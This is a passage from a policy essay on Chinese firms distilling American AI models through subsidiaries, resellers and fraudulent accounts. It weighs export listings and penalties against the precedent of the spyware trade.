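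Its main example is a set of sales that the Financial Times had just revealed. OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

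The sales were legal, which weakens the comparison. The 1260H list restricts what the Defense Department buys but doesn't forbid American companies to sell to the firms on it. Unlike QuaDream, then, the Singapore subsidiaries weren't evading an export control. The sales show that the US government had no general rule on access to American models, not that an existing rule failed.

In the spyware trade, the seller moves to escape its own government's rules, while in distillation the Chinese buyer moves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't easily leave the United States, so Washington can regulate the supply of the leading American models by instructing a few companies. But a Chinese buyer can set up a subsidiary or pay a reseller much more easily than a spyware firm can move its business. The Council's argument holds for buyers, who could easily avoid a rule that mentions only China.

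A rule could be based on a company's ownership instead of its location, as BIS's November restriction on overseas data centres is. Anthropic also bans foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies but admits the ban is hard to enforce, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts, the ban did not stop Alibaba from using Claude.

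A practical advantage of OpenAI's more open policy is that the company knows who some of its Chinese-owned customers are. OpenAI said it allowed them only where it could enforce its safeguards, and that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. In June OpenAI suspended API users connected with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US government. A laboratory can more easily monitor a customer that signs up under its real name than one that uses thousands of false names. But a customer using its real name can start distilling without committing fraud, and the laboratory may not notice in time.

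The Council proposes checks on resellers and owners, tracking of individuals who move between companies, screening of American investment, and cooperation with allies. The Intellexa and Candiru cases support tracking individuals and screening investment. The Council also calls BIS's Affiliates Rule a good start, but the rule was suspended at the time. Even in force, it would not have affected Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, because Alibaba is not on the Entity List.

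### Why listing transfer stations would achieve less

The spyware listings hurt NSO without visibly reducing spying across the industry. For transfer stations, the gap between harm to the listed operator and any reduction in the wider activity would probably be larger, because a station is so easy to replace. It needs free software, a rented server and a supply of accounts, whereas NSO spent $59 million on research in a single year.

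Suppose 50 stations serve Chinese developers and BIS shuts down one a month by listing it. If a replacement takes two weeks to appear, an average of half a station, or 1% of the total, is missing at any time. If a replacement took two years, as it might for a company that had to develop its own hacking tools, 24 of the 50 would be missing. These numbers are invented, and in practice a listing might not close a station, because one that buys nothing covered by US export rules could ignore it.

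BIS is also slow enough that a transfer station could open, make money and close before being listed. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, since 2024. BIS listed it and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November 2026, its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it has complied with export rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that several departments had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026).

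Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers and brokers of spyware in Mexico alone. Some had been in business since at least 2011, yet researchers needed leaked files and official Mexican documents to find them. The resellers appear to have written misleading contracts that hid the product and NSO's part in the sale. A transfer station is even harder to trace if it opens its accounts with forged or borrowed identities.

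Penalties would do more against businesses that are slow to replace. Few Chinese companies can train a leading model, and a developer such as Moonshot could not quickly reopen under a new name with the same chips, staff and customers. Some of the businesses that resellers depend on are also hard to replace. For example, many stations advertise on Taobao, which belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba has far more to lose from American penalties than any reseller, and if it removed those advertisements, resellers would have to look for customers elsewhere.
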